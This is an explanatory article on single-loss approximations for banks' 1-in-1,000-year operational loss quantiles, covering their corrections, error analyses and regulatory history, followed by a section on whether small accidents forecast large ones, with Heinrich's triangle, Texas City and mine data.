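Even a bank that knew its severity distribution had to calculate the quantile of the yearly total. Most distributions have no exact formula for this, so banks often simulated many years of losses on a computer. For the company with 5,000 errors a year, simulating 100,000 years requires about 500 million random severities, and only about 100 of those years exceed the 99.9 percent quantile. Böcker and Klüppelberg objected that such results remain a "black box", because users can learn how each input affects the answer only by changing it and rerunning the calculation.

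Their alternative, published in *Risk* magazine in 2005, starts from the theorem in the previous section and takes three steps:

1. For a very high level x, P(S > x) ≈ λ(1 − F(x)).
2. The quantile at level κ is the x for which P(S > x) equals 1 − κ. Hence λ(1 − F(x)) ≈ 1 − κ.
3. Dividing by λ gives 1 − F(x) ≈ (1 − κ)/λ, or F(x) ≈ 1 − (1 − κ)/λ.

The result is

quantile of S at level κ ≈ quantile of X at level 1 − (1 − κ)/λ

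Peters and colleagues call formulas of this type single-loss approximations. With 5,000 errors a year and κ = 99.9 percent, (1 − κ)/λ is 0.001/5,000, or 1 in 5 million. The company makes 5 million errors in 1,000 years, and on average one of them costs more than the amount the formula gives.

Böcker and Klüppelberg work out the formula for common severity distributions:

- Pareto: θ[(λ/(1 − κ))^(1/α) − 1]
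- Lognormal: exp[μ − σΦ^(−1)((1 − κ)/λ)]
- Weibull with shape τ below 1: θ[ln(λ/(1 − κ))]^(1/τ)

Here Φ^(−1) is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. The Pareto formula comes from setting (1 + x/θ)^−α equal to (1 − κ)/λ and solving for x.

The company from the earlier sections has Pareto severities with α = 1.5 and an average error of $20, so θ is $10. Dividing its expected 5,000 errors by 1 − κ, or 0.001, gives 5 million. Raising this to the power 1/1.5 gives about 29,240, and multiplying by $10 gives $292,000. The correct 1-in-1,000-year total is about $390,000. The formula's result is lower because it omits the roughly $100,000 that ordinary errors cost in the same year. Later researchers added the mean correction, which supplies most of the difference.

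In a lognormal example with 100 expected events, μ = 0 and σ = 2, the probability (1 − κ)/λ is 1 in 100,000, for which Φ^(−1) is −4.265. The formula gives e^8.53, or about 5,060, compared with the exact figure of 5,853 from the first section.

Böcker and Klüppelberg compared the Pareto formula with simulations for α = 1.5 and α = 1.1. The approximation was better for α = 1.1, which gives the heavier tail, so they expected it to be very good for bank losses.

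De Fontnouvelle and colleagues estimated from the survey data that a $100 billion bank could have 500 losses above $10,000 a year. They simulated such a bank with Pareto severities and α = 1, and found that it would need $5 billion in capital. This result is a separate check on the single-loss formula, which gives the same amount for the 99.9 percent quantile: $10,000 × 500/0.001.

They used this example to argue that so heavy a tail leads to implausible capital requirements. The formula makes it easy to see how the result depends on α if everything else about the bank stays the same:

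| Tail exponent α | 1-in-1,000-year loss according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | $23 million |
| 1.5 | $63 million |
| 1.2 | $560 million |
| 1.0 | $5 billion |
| 0.8 | $133 billion |
| 0.7 | $1.4 trillion |

All these exponents lie within the range that Böcker and Klüppelberg took from Moscadelli. The last figure is 14 times the size of the bank, so a Pareto tail with α = 0.7 cannot continue that far. An estimate of α from losses of a few million dollars does not show where the tail ends.

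### What drops out of the formula

Böcker and Klüppelberg pointed out that the quantile depends only on the tail of the severity distribution. They wrote that modelling the whole distribution is "superfluous" for this purpose. The formula contains λ and F only in the product λ(1 − F(x)), the expected number of events per year that cost more than x.

If the company with 5,000 errors a year prevented every error that costs less than $1,000, it would eliminate 99.9 percent of its errors and about 85 percent of its expected yearly cost. Only about five errors a year would remain, but each would be about 1,000 times as likely to be very large. The product λ(1 − F(x)) would therefore stay the same for large x, and the formula would still give $292,000. An ordinary year would cost the company far less. The total in a 1-in-1,000 year would fall by roughly the same amount, $85,000, but the large error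 that causes most of it would be just as likely as before.

For the same reason, a bank can ignore losses below €10,000 without changing the result. Discarding them lowers λ and raises the share of large losses by the same factor.

The formula uses only the average number of losses. Real counts often vary more than a Poisson count, for example because some years are busier than others. Böcker and Klüppelberg covered this case with the negative binomial distribution, in which λ varies randomly from year to year. If λ is 2,500 in half of all years and 7,500 in the other half, the average chance of a total above a very high x is still about 5,000(1 − F(x)). But the variation matters a great deal in ordinary years, because the company's expected cost is $50,000 in a quiet year and $150,000 in a busy one.

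The company can't learn much about the tail from its most common errors. In three years of records, only about 15 errors cost more than $1,000. To estimate the 1-in-1,000-year loss, it must extrapolate from these to an error that happens once in 5 million. If the smaller errors follow the same Pareto curve as the large ones, they help estimate α, but the formula gives no reason to believe they do.

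### Longer periods and several business lines

Over t years, a bank expects λt events instead of λ. Putting λt into the Pareto formula gives the rule

quantile over t years ≈ t^(1/α) × quantile over one year

Risk managers often scale risk by the square root of time instead, so that ten years carry about 3.2 times the risk of one. This rule comes from the bell curve and requires a finite variance, so it doesn't apply to tails as heavy as those in the bank data. Böcker and Klüppelberg add that even with a finite variance, the rule is not justified this far into the tail.

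The ten-year quantile is 4.6 times the one-year quantile when α = 1.5, 10 times when α = 1, and 27 times when α = 0.7. The authors concluded that operational risk "can be a long-term killer".

The reason is that a ten-year period offers ten times as many chances for a huge event. For the decade's total to have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding some level, each year can have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that large. The heavier the tail, the larger a loss has to be before it is ten times as rare.

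Growth has the same effect as time. A company that makes ten times as many errors in one year, with the same severity distribution, also multiplies its quantile by 10^(1/α).

This caused a problem for banks with several business lines. The Basel Committee required banks to add up their estimates for each kind of operational risk. A bank could hold less capital only if it convinced its supervisor that its assumptions about correlations were sound. The rule treated the simple sum as cautious, since business lines rarely have their worst year together.

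Suppose two independent business lines have the same Pareto severities and each has a 1-in-1,000-year loss of $1 billion. Together they have twice as many events, so the formula multiplies the quantile of one line by 2^(1/α). With α = 1.5, the combined figure is about $1.6 billion, so adding the two estimates to get $2 billion is cautious. With α = 0.8, it is about $2.4 billion, and a bank that holds $2 billion has too little. *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) discusses the difficulties with diversification that such models create.

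### From the largest loss of a year to the 1-in-1,000-year total

The Pareto formula requires θ, λ and α. Böcker and Klüppelberg also found a version for banks with too little data to estimate all three. It starts from the most probable value of the largest loss in a year, which an experienced manager might be able to guess.

If the number of events follows a Poisson distribution, so does the number of events that cost more than x, with a mean of λ(1 − F(x)). The largest event stays at or below x if there are no such events, which has the probability

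P(largest loss ≤ x) = e^(−λ(1 − F(x)))

The most probable value is the peak of the corresponding density. For a Pareto distribution, the peak lies where λ(1 − F(x)) equals 1 + 1/α. At the quantile of the yearly total, λ(1 − F(x)) is only 1 − κ. Losses at the quantile are therefore rarer by a factor of (1 + 1/α)/(1 − κ). In a Pareto tail, a loss that is k times as rare is k^(1/α) times as large, and so

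quantile at level κ ≈ ((1 + 1/α)/(1 − κ))^(1/α) × most probable largest loss

λ and θ cancel out. For the company with 5,000 errors and α = 1.5, the most likely size of the year's largest error is about $2,070. The multiplier at the 99.9 percent level is about 141, which again gives $292,000.

For the heavier tails in the bank data, Böcker and Klüppelberg calculated these multipliers:

| Level κ of the quantile | α = 1.2 | α = 1.0 | α = 0.8 |
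|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 77 | 200 | 871 |
| 99.9% | 524 | 2,000 | 15,496 |
| 99.95% | 934 | 4,000 | 36,857 |

If the most probable largest loss is €1 million, a bank would need capital of €524 million with α = 1.2, €2 billion with α = 1 and about €15.5 billion with α = 0.8. A loss the size of Société Générale's falls between the last two amounts.

Böcker and Klüppelberg acknowledged that estimating the most probable largest loss from records is hardly practical. A bank would need the largest loss from each of many years, and its business would change too much in that time for the early years to be comparable with the later ones. They suggested asking an experienced risk manager instead. This suited the Basel rules, which already required banks to use expert judgement about severe losses.

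However, the manager would have to answer a rather unnatural question, because with α = 1 the largest loss exceeds its most probable value in 86 percent of years. A manager asked about the largest loss of a normal year may well name the amount that the largest loss exceeds in half of all years. That amount is 2.9 times the most probable value, and it would make the capital estimate 2.9 times too high. A mistake about α can distort the estimate far more. At the 99.9 percent level, the estimate is thirty times as high if α is 0.8 instead of 1.2, and a manager's memory of the largest losses in past years is a poor guide to which value is right.

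## 2006 to 2017: where the formula is accurate and where it fails

The 2005 formula counts only the largest loss, so its 1-in-1,000-year total for the company with 5,000 errors is about $100,000 too low. *Operational VAR: meaningful means* (Böcker and Sprittulla, 2006) refines the formula for severities with a finite mean, which greatly reduces this shortfall.

### The mean correction

The refined formula adds the expected yearly total. If m is the mean severity, then

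quantile of S at level κ ≈ quantile of X at level 1 − (1 − κ)/λ + λm

To see why λm is the next term, suppose that one event in the year is enormous. Severities are independent, so the enormous event has no bearing on what the other events cost. If the count is Poisson, it has no bearing on their number either, and the company should still expect λ other events. Together they cost about λm. For the total to exceed x, the enormous event therefore only has to exceed x − λm:

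P(S > x) ≈ λ(1 − F(x − λm))

Setting the right-hand side equal to 1 − κ and solving for x gives the refined formula. When there are many events, the total loss from the ordinary ones varies little compared with its size, so its average matters more than its variation.

For the company with 5,000 errors and α = 1.5, λm is $100,000:

| Level κ | Original formula | With the mean correction | Correct yearly total |
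|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,600 | $105,000 | $96,000 |
| 90% | $14,000 | $114,000 | $110,000 |
| 99% | $63,000 | $163,000 | $165,000 |
| 99.9% | $292,000 | $392,000 | $390,000 |
| 99.99% | $1.36 million | $1.46 million | $1.5 million |

At the 99 percent level, the original formula puts the 1-in-100-year total below the cost of an average year. The corrected formula is close to correct at that level and above. It is too high at 50 percent because the mean includes rare, very large errors that don't occur in most years.

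### Degen's error formula

Degen (2010) said in *Diversification Benefits*, a talk at an operational risk forum in Toronto, that at least one "systemically important" bank was calculating its regulatory capital with the uncorrected formula. Degen added that no one had yet studied the formula's accuracy in detail.

He defined the relative error as the formula's estimate divided by the true quantile, minus 1. For a Poisson number of events and Pareto severities with ξ below 1, where ξ = 1/α, the leading term of this error is

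−λ^(1−ξ) (1 − κ)^ξ / (1 − ξ)

One can derive this expression from the mean correction. For a Pareto distribution whose smallest loss is 1, the tail is x^(−1/ξ), the mean is 1/(1 − ξ), and the original formula gives a quantile of (λ/(1 − κ))^ξ. Dividing the expected total, λ/(1 − ξ), by this quantile gives Degen's term without the minus sign. The leading error is thus the omitted mean correction as a fraction of the formula's estimate. In *The Calculation of Minimum Regulatory Capital using Single-Loss Approximations*, Degen accordingly described his contribution as an "analytical justification" of what Böcker and Sprittulla had found empirically.

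The error grows with the number of events because the expected total is proportional to λ, while the rare loss grows only as λ^ξ. With ξ = 0.5, having 100 times as many events multiplies the expected total by 100 but the formula's estimate by only 10. Heavier tails make the error smaller because they raise the rare loss much more than they raise the mean.

Degen simulated a million sums of 100 Pareto losses with ξ = 0.5 (α = 2). Fixing the number of losses, instead of letting it vary, makes little difference here. Each loss averages 2, so the expected total is 200.

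At the 99 percent level, the original formula gives the square root of 100/0.01, which is 100. The leading error is −200 percent, because the estimate of 100 is missing 200. A positive estimate can't be more than 100 percent too low, so the leading term alone is useless as a measure of the error here. Relative to the corrected quantile of 300, the estimate is 67 percent too low.

At the 99.9 percent level, the original formula gives 316, with a leading error of −63 percent. The corrected quantile is 516, so the original estimate is 39 percent too low. Degen concluded that the formula "vastly underestimates" regulatory capital in such cases, and that the next term explained most of the discrepancy.

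The table shows how much of the corrected 1-in-1,000-year total the original formula omits when the average error costs $20:

| Expected errors per year | α = 1.2 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3% | 7% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 25% | 69% |
| 500,000 | 12% | 61% | 96% |

The omission matters little for a bank with a few hundred losses a year and the very heavy tails that Moscadelli estimated. The formula is least accurate for a company with very many small losses and a moderately heavy tail. With 500,000 errors a year and α = 2, losses total $10 million in an average year and about $10.4 million in a 1-in-1,000 year. The original formula gives only the difference, about $450,000, which is the size of the one rare, large error.

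### A test on bank losses

Hess, in *Can the single-loss approximation method compete with the standard monte carlo simulation technique?*, agreed with Degen's warning against naive use but reported much better results in practice. He fitted a lognormal severity distribution to SAS OpRisk Global Data, a large database of operational losses. For this distribution, he found the single-loss approximation "astonishingly exact", with estimates closer to the true quantile than those from a simulation of one million losses.

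One million simulated losses is a fairly weak benchmark. For a bank with 100 losses a year, that is 10,000 simulated years, of which only about ten exceed the 99.9 percent quantile. When the tail is heavy, an estimate based on the tenth-largest of 10,000 annual totals can easily be far off.

Hess also fitted a gamma distribution, which he called medium-tailed, and found that the approximation significantly underestimated the 99.9 percent quantile. This is consistent with the theory, because the gamma distribution's tail falls about as fast as an exponential curve, so the distribution is not subexponential and the theorem does not apply to it. The formula's accuracy on the same database therefore depends on which distribution the analyst fits. "Exact" also means only that the formula matches the fitted model's 1-in-1,000-year total, and the model may be wrong about real losses.

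### When one event dominates a sum of many

The theorem of the 1960s and 1970s keeps the expected number of events fixed and lets the level x grow without limit. A company with 5,000 events needs to know which levels are high enough for the formula to be accurate with that many events. The answer comes from large deviations theory, which studies sums that end up far from their expected value. *Large deviations for solutions to stochastic recurrence equations under Kesten's condition*, by Buraczewski, Damek and colleagues, credits the main results for heavy tails to A. V. Nagaev, who published them in 1969, and to S. V. Nagaev. The paper proves similar results for sequences in which each value depends on the one before.

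Total losses can exceed their expected value by an amount y in two ways. Many events can each cost slightly more than usual, with a probability roughly given by a bell curve, or one event can cost about y, with a probability of about λ(1 − F(y)). The bell-curve probability falls much faster as y grows, so beyond some level a single event is the more likely cause.

Suppose the company has 5,000 errors averaging $20 each, but α is 3, so the variance is finite. The standard deviation of the yearly total is about $2,830.

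| Amount above the expected $100,000 | Probability from many slightly larger errors | Probability from one large error |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 400 |
| $9,500 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 2,700 |
| $20,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 25,000 |

Single errors take over at about $9,500, or 3.4 standard deviations. For a general estimate of this point, compare the logarithms of the two probabilities. Leaving out constants, the bell curve gives −y²/(2v), where v is the variance of the yearly total, and the single event gives ln λ − α ln y. Near the crossing, y is roughly proportional to the square root of λ, so ln y is about half of ln λ. Equating the two expressions then gives

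y ≈ √v × √((α − 2) ln λ)

For this company, that is 2.9 standard deviations, somewhat below the 3.4 in the table because of the constants.

At the 99.9 percent level, the corrected formula puts the company's total losses at $106,800, only 3 percent below the correct amount of roughly $110,000. Yet at this level, the total is more likely to come from many slightly larger errors than from one large one. An accurate estimate therefore doesn't prove that a single event caused the total.

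When α is below 2, the variance is infinite, and the largest errors already cause much of the ordinary variation from year to year. Once the excess is well above a normal year's largest error, a single event accounts for most of it. With α = 1.5, that largest error is most likely to be about $2,070, so an excess of $292,000 is far above the level at which a single event dominates.

*Large deviations of heavy-tailed random sums with applications in insurance and finance* extends the theory to a random number of events, including the Poisson case, for Pareto-type tails. *Large deviations of heavy-tailed sums with applications in insurance* (Mikosch and Nagaev, 1999) applies large deviations to reinsurance and the probability of ruin.

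These results lead to a rule of thumb for the original formula. It uses λ(1 − F(x)), whereas a better approximation is λ(1 − F(x − λm)). For a Pareto tail and a large x, the second expression is larger than the first by a factor of about

(1 − λm/x)^−α

The factor is close to 1 only if x is far above the expected total, λm. With α = 1.5, the true probability is 2.8 times the original formula's at twice the expected total, about 17 percent higher at ten times, and 1.5 percent higher at 100 times. The original formula is therefore roughly right only for yearly totals at least ten times as high as expected.

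The corrected formula has a weaker requirement. The amount above the expected total must be large compared with the usual year-to-year variation, but it can be small compared with the expected total.

### Two lognormal tails with 100 events a year

The theorem holds for both of Shevchenko's lognormal examples (λ = 100, μ = 0), but the approximation is "very bad" for σ = 1, though it works for σ = 2.

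The figures at the 99.9 percent level show why:

| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly total | 165 | 739 |
| Original formula | 71 | 5,060 |
| With the mean correction | 236 | 5,800 |
| Correct 1-in-1,000-year total | about 270 | 5,853 |
| Share of years above that total in which one event alone exceeds it | 0.1% | 72% |

With σ = 2, the single-loss estimate is nearly seven times the expected total, and the mean correction leaves an error of about 1 percent. With σ = 1, the single-loss estimate is less than half the expected total. The correction improves it greatly but still leaves it about 13 percent too low, because an extreme year usually results from several fairly large losses.

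The rule of thumb shows roughly how far into the tail the theorem becomes useful. A single event costs ten times the expected yearly total about once in 2,400 years with σ = 2, but only about once in 160 billion years with σ = 1. For any decision a company could face, the σ = 1 total therefore behaves like an ordinary sum of many losses, even though the loss distribution is subexponential.

Shevchenko found that a gamma distribution, shifted and scaled to have the right mean, variance and skewness, did better than the heavy-tail approximation for σ = 1 but did badly for σ = 2. He noted that the heavy-tail approximation becomes more accurate for Pareto-type severities with infinite variance or an infinite mean. Peters and colleagues warned that such formulas "may be inaccurate outside of the neighborhood of infinity" and wrote that good practice often requires banks to check them with numerical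 methods.

### The correction fails near α = 1

The mean correction fixes the formula's main weakness when tails are not too heavy. It creates a new problem for very heavy tails, where the original formula is most accurate, because the mean severity grows without limit as α falls towards 1, and so does the correction.

Opdyke (2017), in *Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions*, gives an example with 25 losses a year from a generalised Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.995, so α is about 1.005. The corrected formula gives a 99.9 percent quantile of $289 million, while a simulation of a billion years gives about $241 million.

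The original formula gives $239 million, which is almost right. The correction multiplies the mean severity of $2 million by 25, which adds $50 million. But losses below $239 million contribute only about $89,000 to that mean. The other $1.9 million comes from larger losses, which occur less than once in 1,000 years. The other losses in a 1-in-1,000 year therefore total only about $2 million, so the correction is more than twenty times too high.

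Opdyke's second example uses the log-gamma distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a gamma distribution. With the same tail exponent and 25 losses a year, the corrected formula gives a 1-in-1,000-year total of $40 billion, while the true figure is about $23 million. The mean of this distribution is $1.6 billion, about 70 times the true total. Nobody could estimate this mean from loss records, because it depends almost entirely on losses that no bank has ever had.

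For α below 1, the mean is infinite, so the correction no longer exists. Degen's analysis supplies a different second term for this case, but that term tends to minus infinity as α rises towards 1, making the estimate far too low instead of too high. The estimate is therefore inaccurate close to α = 1, on both sides, and this value lies in the middle of the range that studies of bank losses had found.

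Few distributions have an α as close to 1 as in these examples, but estimates of α from small samples vary widely and can be that close by chance. Opdyke simulated banks with a true ξ of 0.85, or α = 1.18, and 25 losses a year. He generated 1,000 ten-year samples, estimated the distribution from each, and calculated the capital. He repeated this 1,000 times, and each time the corrected formula gave a higher average capital than a repaired version.

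In one of the worst repetitions, the average estimate was $75 million with the corrected formula and $35 million with the repaired one, compared with a true quantile of $32 million. The medians were almost the same, at about $26 million, so the corrected formula worked in most samples. A few samples produced enormous estimates, the largest being $36 billion.

Some banks had tried to avoid implausible capital figures by allowing only estimates with a finite mean. Opdyke points out that this makes the problem worse. If the unrestricted estimate of α is 0.9, the restriction pushes it to just above 1, where the mean correction is largest.

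### Two repairs

Opdyke's repair relies on a third version of the formula, which Degen had derived for α = 1. In place of the full mean, it uses the area under the severity tail up to the single-loss quantile q:

quantile of S ≈ q + λ × (integral of 1 − F(s) from 0 to q)

The integral is finite even when the mean is infinite. With 25 losses a year, α = 1 and θ = $10,000, q is $250 million and the second term is only about $2.5 million.

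Opdyke uses the ordinary mean correction when ξ is below about 0.85 and the infinite-mean version when it is above about 1.15. Between these values, he uses a smooth curve that passes through the α = 1 correction at ξ = 1. He found the endpoints by plotting the formula and seeing where it begins to diverge. They vary somewhat between distributions, but using 0.85 and 1.15 for all of them barely changed his results.

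Hernández, Tejero and colleagues (2012), in *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables*, start from the largest loss and treat the sum of all the others as a disturbance. Their method builds up the estimate in stages:

1. Calculate the quantile of the year's largest loss, Q0. For a very high level, this is almost the same as the single-loss estimate.
2. Add the expected sum of the other losses, given that the largest is exactly Q0. None of the others can then exceed Q0. If the count is Poisson, their expected sum is λ times the contribution that losses up to Q0 make to the mean.
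3. Add a term for how much the sum of the other losses varies, and, if necessary, further terms of the same kind.

Because every average includes only losses up to Q0, all the terms are finite and the same formulas work for any α. In Opdyke's first example, the correction for the other losses adds about $2.2 million, bringing the estimate to $241 million. For the company with α = 1.5 and 5,000 errors, it adds about $99,100, compared with $100,000 from the ordinary mean correction, so the ordinary correction is good enough there.

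Hernández and colleagues found that adding terms improves the estimate up to a certain order, after which each further term makes it worse. Opdyke saw almost no benefit after the second term.

Opdyke tested both repairs on twelve severity distributions with 25 losses a year, again using a billion simulated years as the standard. He set ξ at 0.99 for the ten that can have an infinite mean. These are his results for three of them at the 99.9 percent level:

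| Severity distribution | True quantile | With the ordinary mean correction | Opdyke's repair | Expansion to second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Pareto | $114.0 million | $125.4 million | $114.3 million | $114.2 million |
| Log-gamma | $113.2 million | $151.9 billion | $113.7 million | $113.5 million |
| Lognormal, σ = 2.2 | $135.8 million | $135.5 million | $135.5 million | $135.8 million |

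Across all twelve, the average error was 0.23 percent for Opdyke's repair and 0.14 percent for the expansion. The lognormal distribution always has a finite mean, so the ordinary correction needs no repair there and was accurate to within 0.3 percent.

The tests cover only 25 losses a year and quantiles far above the expected total. They show that the problem near α = 1 is solved, but they don't cover cases like the lognormal with σ = 1, in which no single loss dominates. A bank can calculate the total numerically in those cases. Shevchenko compared several methods and found that one based on the fast Fourier transform was typically the fastest. It gave five correct digits in cases where a simulation would have needed several days. The formulas are still useful when a bank has to repeat the calculation for thousands of possible severity distributions, as in Opdyke's simulations.

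### Errors that a better formula leaves untouched

Opdyke distinguishes three sources of error in a capital estimate. Approximation error comes from the formula, and the repairs nearly eliminate it. Sampling error arises because a bank estimates the parameters from a limited number of losses, and modelling error arises because the bank may choose the wrong severity distribution.

A formula in Opdyke's paper shows how large a sample has to be. Suppose a company makes no assumption about the shape of the severity tail and wants to know a high quantile to within 10 percent, with a margin of two standard deviations. For a Pareto tail and a small tail probability p, the required number of losses comes to about

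400/(α²p)

The 1-in-1,000-year estimate for the company with 5,000 errors a year uses the severity quantile at p = 1 in 5 million. With α = 1.5, the company would need about 890 million recorded errors, or 178,000 years of data. A larger company would collect errors faster but would also need a more extreme quantile, so the number of years would stay the same. Opdyke cites a similar calculation by Shevchenko, in which a relatively light lognormal tail required 50,000 to 100,000 years of data.

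A company needs far fewer recorded losses if it assumes a particular distribution and uses its data only to estimate the parameters, but the result then depends on that assumption. Opdyke notes that the usual statistical tests often select the wrong distribution, because severe losses are scarce and the records mix losses of different kinds.

Sampling error also makes quantile estimates too high on average, even if the estimate of ξ is right on average. With 25 losses a year, raising ξ by 0.1 multiplies the 99.9 percent quantile of a Pareto tail by about 2.75, and lowering it by 0.1 divides the quantile by the same factor. If both errors are equally likely, the average estimate is about 56 percent too high. A more accurate formula does not reduce this bias, and the bias is one reason the average estimate in Opdyke's simulation exceeded the true quantile even after the repair.

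### The end of internal models

In 2016, the Basel Committee proposed abolishing internal models for operational risk, and it adopted the change in 2017. It argued that the models were too complex and that banks' differing modelling practices made their capital figures hard to compare. The formula's sensitivity to α supports the second argument.

The replacement calculates capital from a bank's income and expenses. National regulators can also let capital depend on the bank's average yearly losses over the past ten years. A ten-year average will hardly ever include a 1-in-1,000 year, which limits its use as a guide to rare events. Opdyke called the proposed method simpler but less sensitive to risk, and reported that specialists in operational risk had criticised it strongly. Opdyke added that insurers still used frequency and severity models, as did people who model catastrophes and credit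 losses.

The European Union already applies the new method, but the United States has taken longer. The law firm Debevoise (2026) reports that a 2023 American proposal met strong opposition because it would have raised capital requirements significantly. The banking agencies published a new version on 19 March 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, 2026). According to the law firm Orrick (2026), this version would stop the largest banks from using internal models under the current "advanced approaches" and introduce an explicit capital requirement for operational risk, calculated by a standard method.

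*One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) noted in May that the proposal set no deadline for banks to comply. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

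## 1931 to today: whether counts of small accidents forecast large ones

A company that estimates its worst year from small losses assumes that small and large losses have something in common. Safety engineers have argued about a similar assumption since 1931, when H. W. Heinrich published the first edition of *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Heinrich worked for the Travelers Insurance Company and also wrote for actuaries. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, he argued that the purpose of accident statistics should determine their form. His own purpose was prevention, for which he thought small accidents mattered most.

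According to Heinrich's book, in a typical group of 330 accidents, 300 injure no one, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, call the triangle one of the longest-lasting and most influential theories in their field.

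### The case for counting small accidents

Suppose a machine leaks oil onto a factory floor. Most workers who slip on it regain their balance, a few bruise an elbow, and on rare occasions someone breaks a hip. The oil causes all of these accidents, and luck determines how bad each one is. Fixing the leak prevents all of them in the same proportion. Heinrich therefore concluded that minor injuries held the "most valuable clues to accident causes".

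Small accidents also provide evidence much sooner than large ones. Suppose a factory averages 300 harmless accidents and one major injury a year, and a new safety programme halves both. The fall from 300 to 150 is far outside the usual variation of about 17 either way, so managers can see it within months. But the chance of a year without a major injury rises only from 37 to 61 percent, so one such year could easily be luck.

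If small and large accidents have the same causes, as Heinrich claimed, then halving the number of accidents halves their expected yearly number, λ, and leaves the severity distribution F unchanged. By the single-loss theorem, the chance that the yearly total exceeds a large amount x is about λ(1 − F(x)), so it also halves. A count of small accidents would then be a good measure of whether the risk of a disaster is rising or falling, but it would not show how high that risk is.

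### Heinrich's data

Nobody can check the ratio against its source. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, tried to find the original research and failed. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a later edition of Heinrich's book, told Manuele that he and his colleague had to rely on the earlier editions.

Those editions differ in ways that Heinrich never explained. In 1931 he wrote that all 330 accidents "have the same cause". In the second edition he wrote only that they were "of the same kind", and in the third he added that they involved the same person. He first gave the size of his sample in 1959, as "over 5,000 cases". At his ratio, more than 4,500 of these would have been accidents without injury, which companies rarely recorded. Manuele doubts that such a database existed.

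The top of the triangle also includes much less severe injuries than many of its users think. Heinrich counted any case reported to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner as a major injury. A minor injury was a scratch or bruise that needed only first aid. Manuele describes a safety director who thought that one death and 30 injuries with days off work in one year confirmed the ratio. Under Heinrich's definitions, all 31 were major injuries. So even if the ratio were accurate, it would not measure how often accidents kill someone, let alone how often they destroy a factory.

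The ratio can't apply to every kind of accident either. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who steps backwards into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. By Heinrich's numbers, the worker would have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt.

Insurance records show that small and large injuries do not fall at the same rate. Manuele cites figures from the National Council on Compensation Insurance on claims by injured American workers between 1999 and 2003. In percentage terms, claims above $50,000 declined only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000. This contradicts a fixed ratio between small and large injuries, but both kinds of claims declined, so they may share some causes.

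### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty instrument showed the level falling while the tower overfilled. Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top, and the rising pressure opened three relief valves. These sent the liquid into a drum whose vent stack was open to the air. It shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

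The explosions and fires killed 15 people, injured 180, and caused more than $1.5 billion in financial losses. All 15 were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

BP's Texas City refinery had a very low rate of personal injuries. In July 2004, its managers told a senior BP executive that the rate was the "best ever". Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that 2005 might also have begun with record safety performance. BP's leaders had considered stepping in at the refinery but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

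Other records from the same refinery looked much worse:

- Accidents had killed 23 workers in the 30 years before the explosion, three of them in 2004.
- Leaks and other releases from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.
- A ruptured pipe caused a fire in March 2004 that did $30 million in damage.

An injury rate can improve in such a place because it mostly reflects slips, falls and similar accidents. It also counts a death the same as a cut that needs stitches. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP measured and rewarded this kind of safety, while budget cuts left equipment in poor repair. Workers told consultants that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not enough about catastrophic accidents. The reported rate may also have been too low, since, according to the refinery's own safety plan, people were not reporting all incidents for fear of the consequences.

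At the Board's urging, BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety* quotes the panel's central finding, that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) also warned that a period without such an accident is "not necessarily an indication that all is well" and can make people complacent.

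The Texas City explosion shows that an injury rate can improve while the danger of an explosion grows, which could not happen if every accident had the same causes. Like the frauds at Barings and Société Générale, it can't show how common such disasters are.

### A test on 27,446 mines

To test whether small accidents usually forecast large ones, Yorio and Moore used the records of 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one fatal accident during a year. For each type of less serious event, they estimated how much one additional event raised the odds of a fatal accident at the same mine the following year.

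They did this first for each type separately. Then they put all the types into one model and allowed for the number of hours that employees worked, because a large mine has more accidents of every kind. An odds ratio of 1.10 means that each additional event goes with 10 percent higher odds of a fatal accident in the next year:

| Type of event | Number of events | Odds ratio, each type separately | Odds ratio, allowing for hours and other types |
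|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The first column of odds ratios supports Heinrich's general idea. Every type of event forecasts deaths, the most severe type most strongly and events without injury most weakly. The second column suggests that much of this is an effect of size. Doubling the hours worked raises the odds of a fatal accident by about 70 percent, and once the model accounts for hours, the two kinds of ordinary injury add almost nothing to the forecast for the next year.

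Heinrich's defenders can cite a simpler comparison from the same study, based on rates per hour worked instead of counts. Compared with other mines, those that later had a fatal accident had about twice the rate of injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays, and nearly seven times the rate of reportable events without injury.

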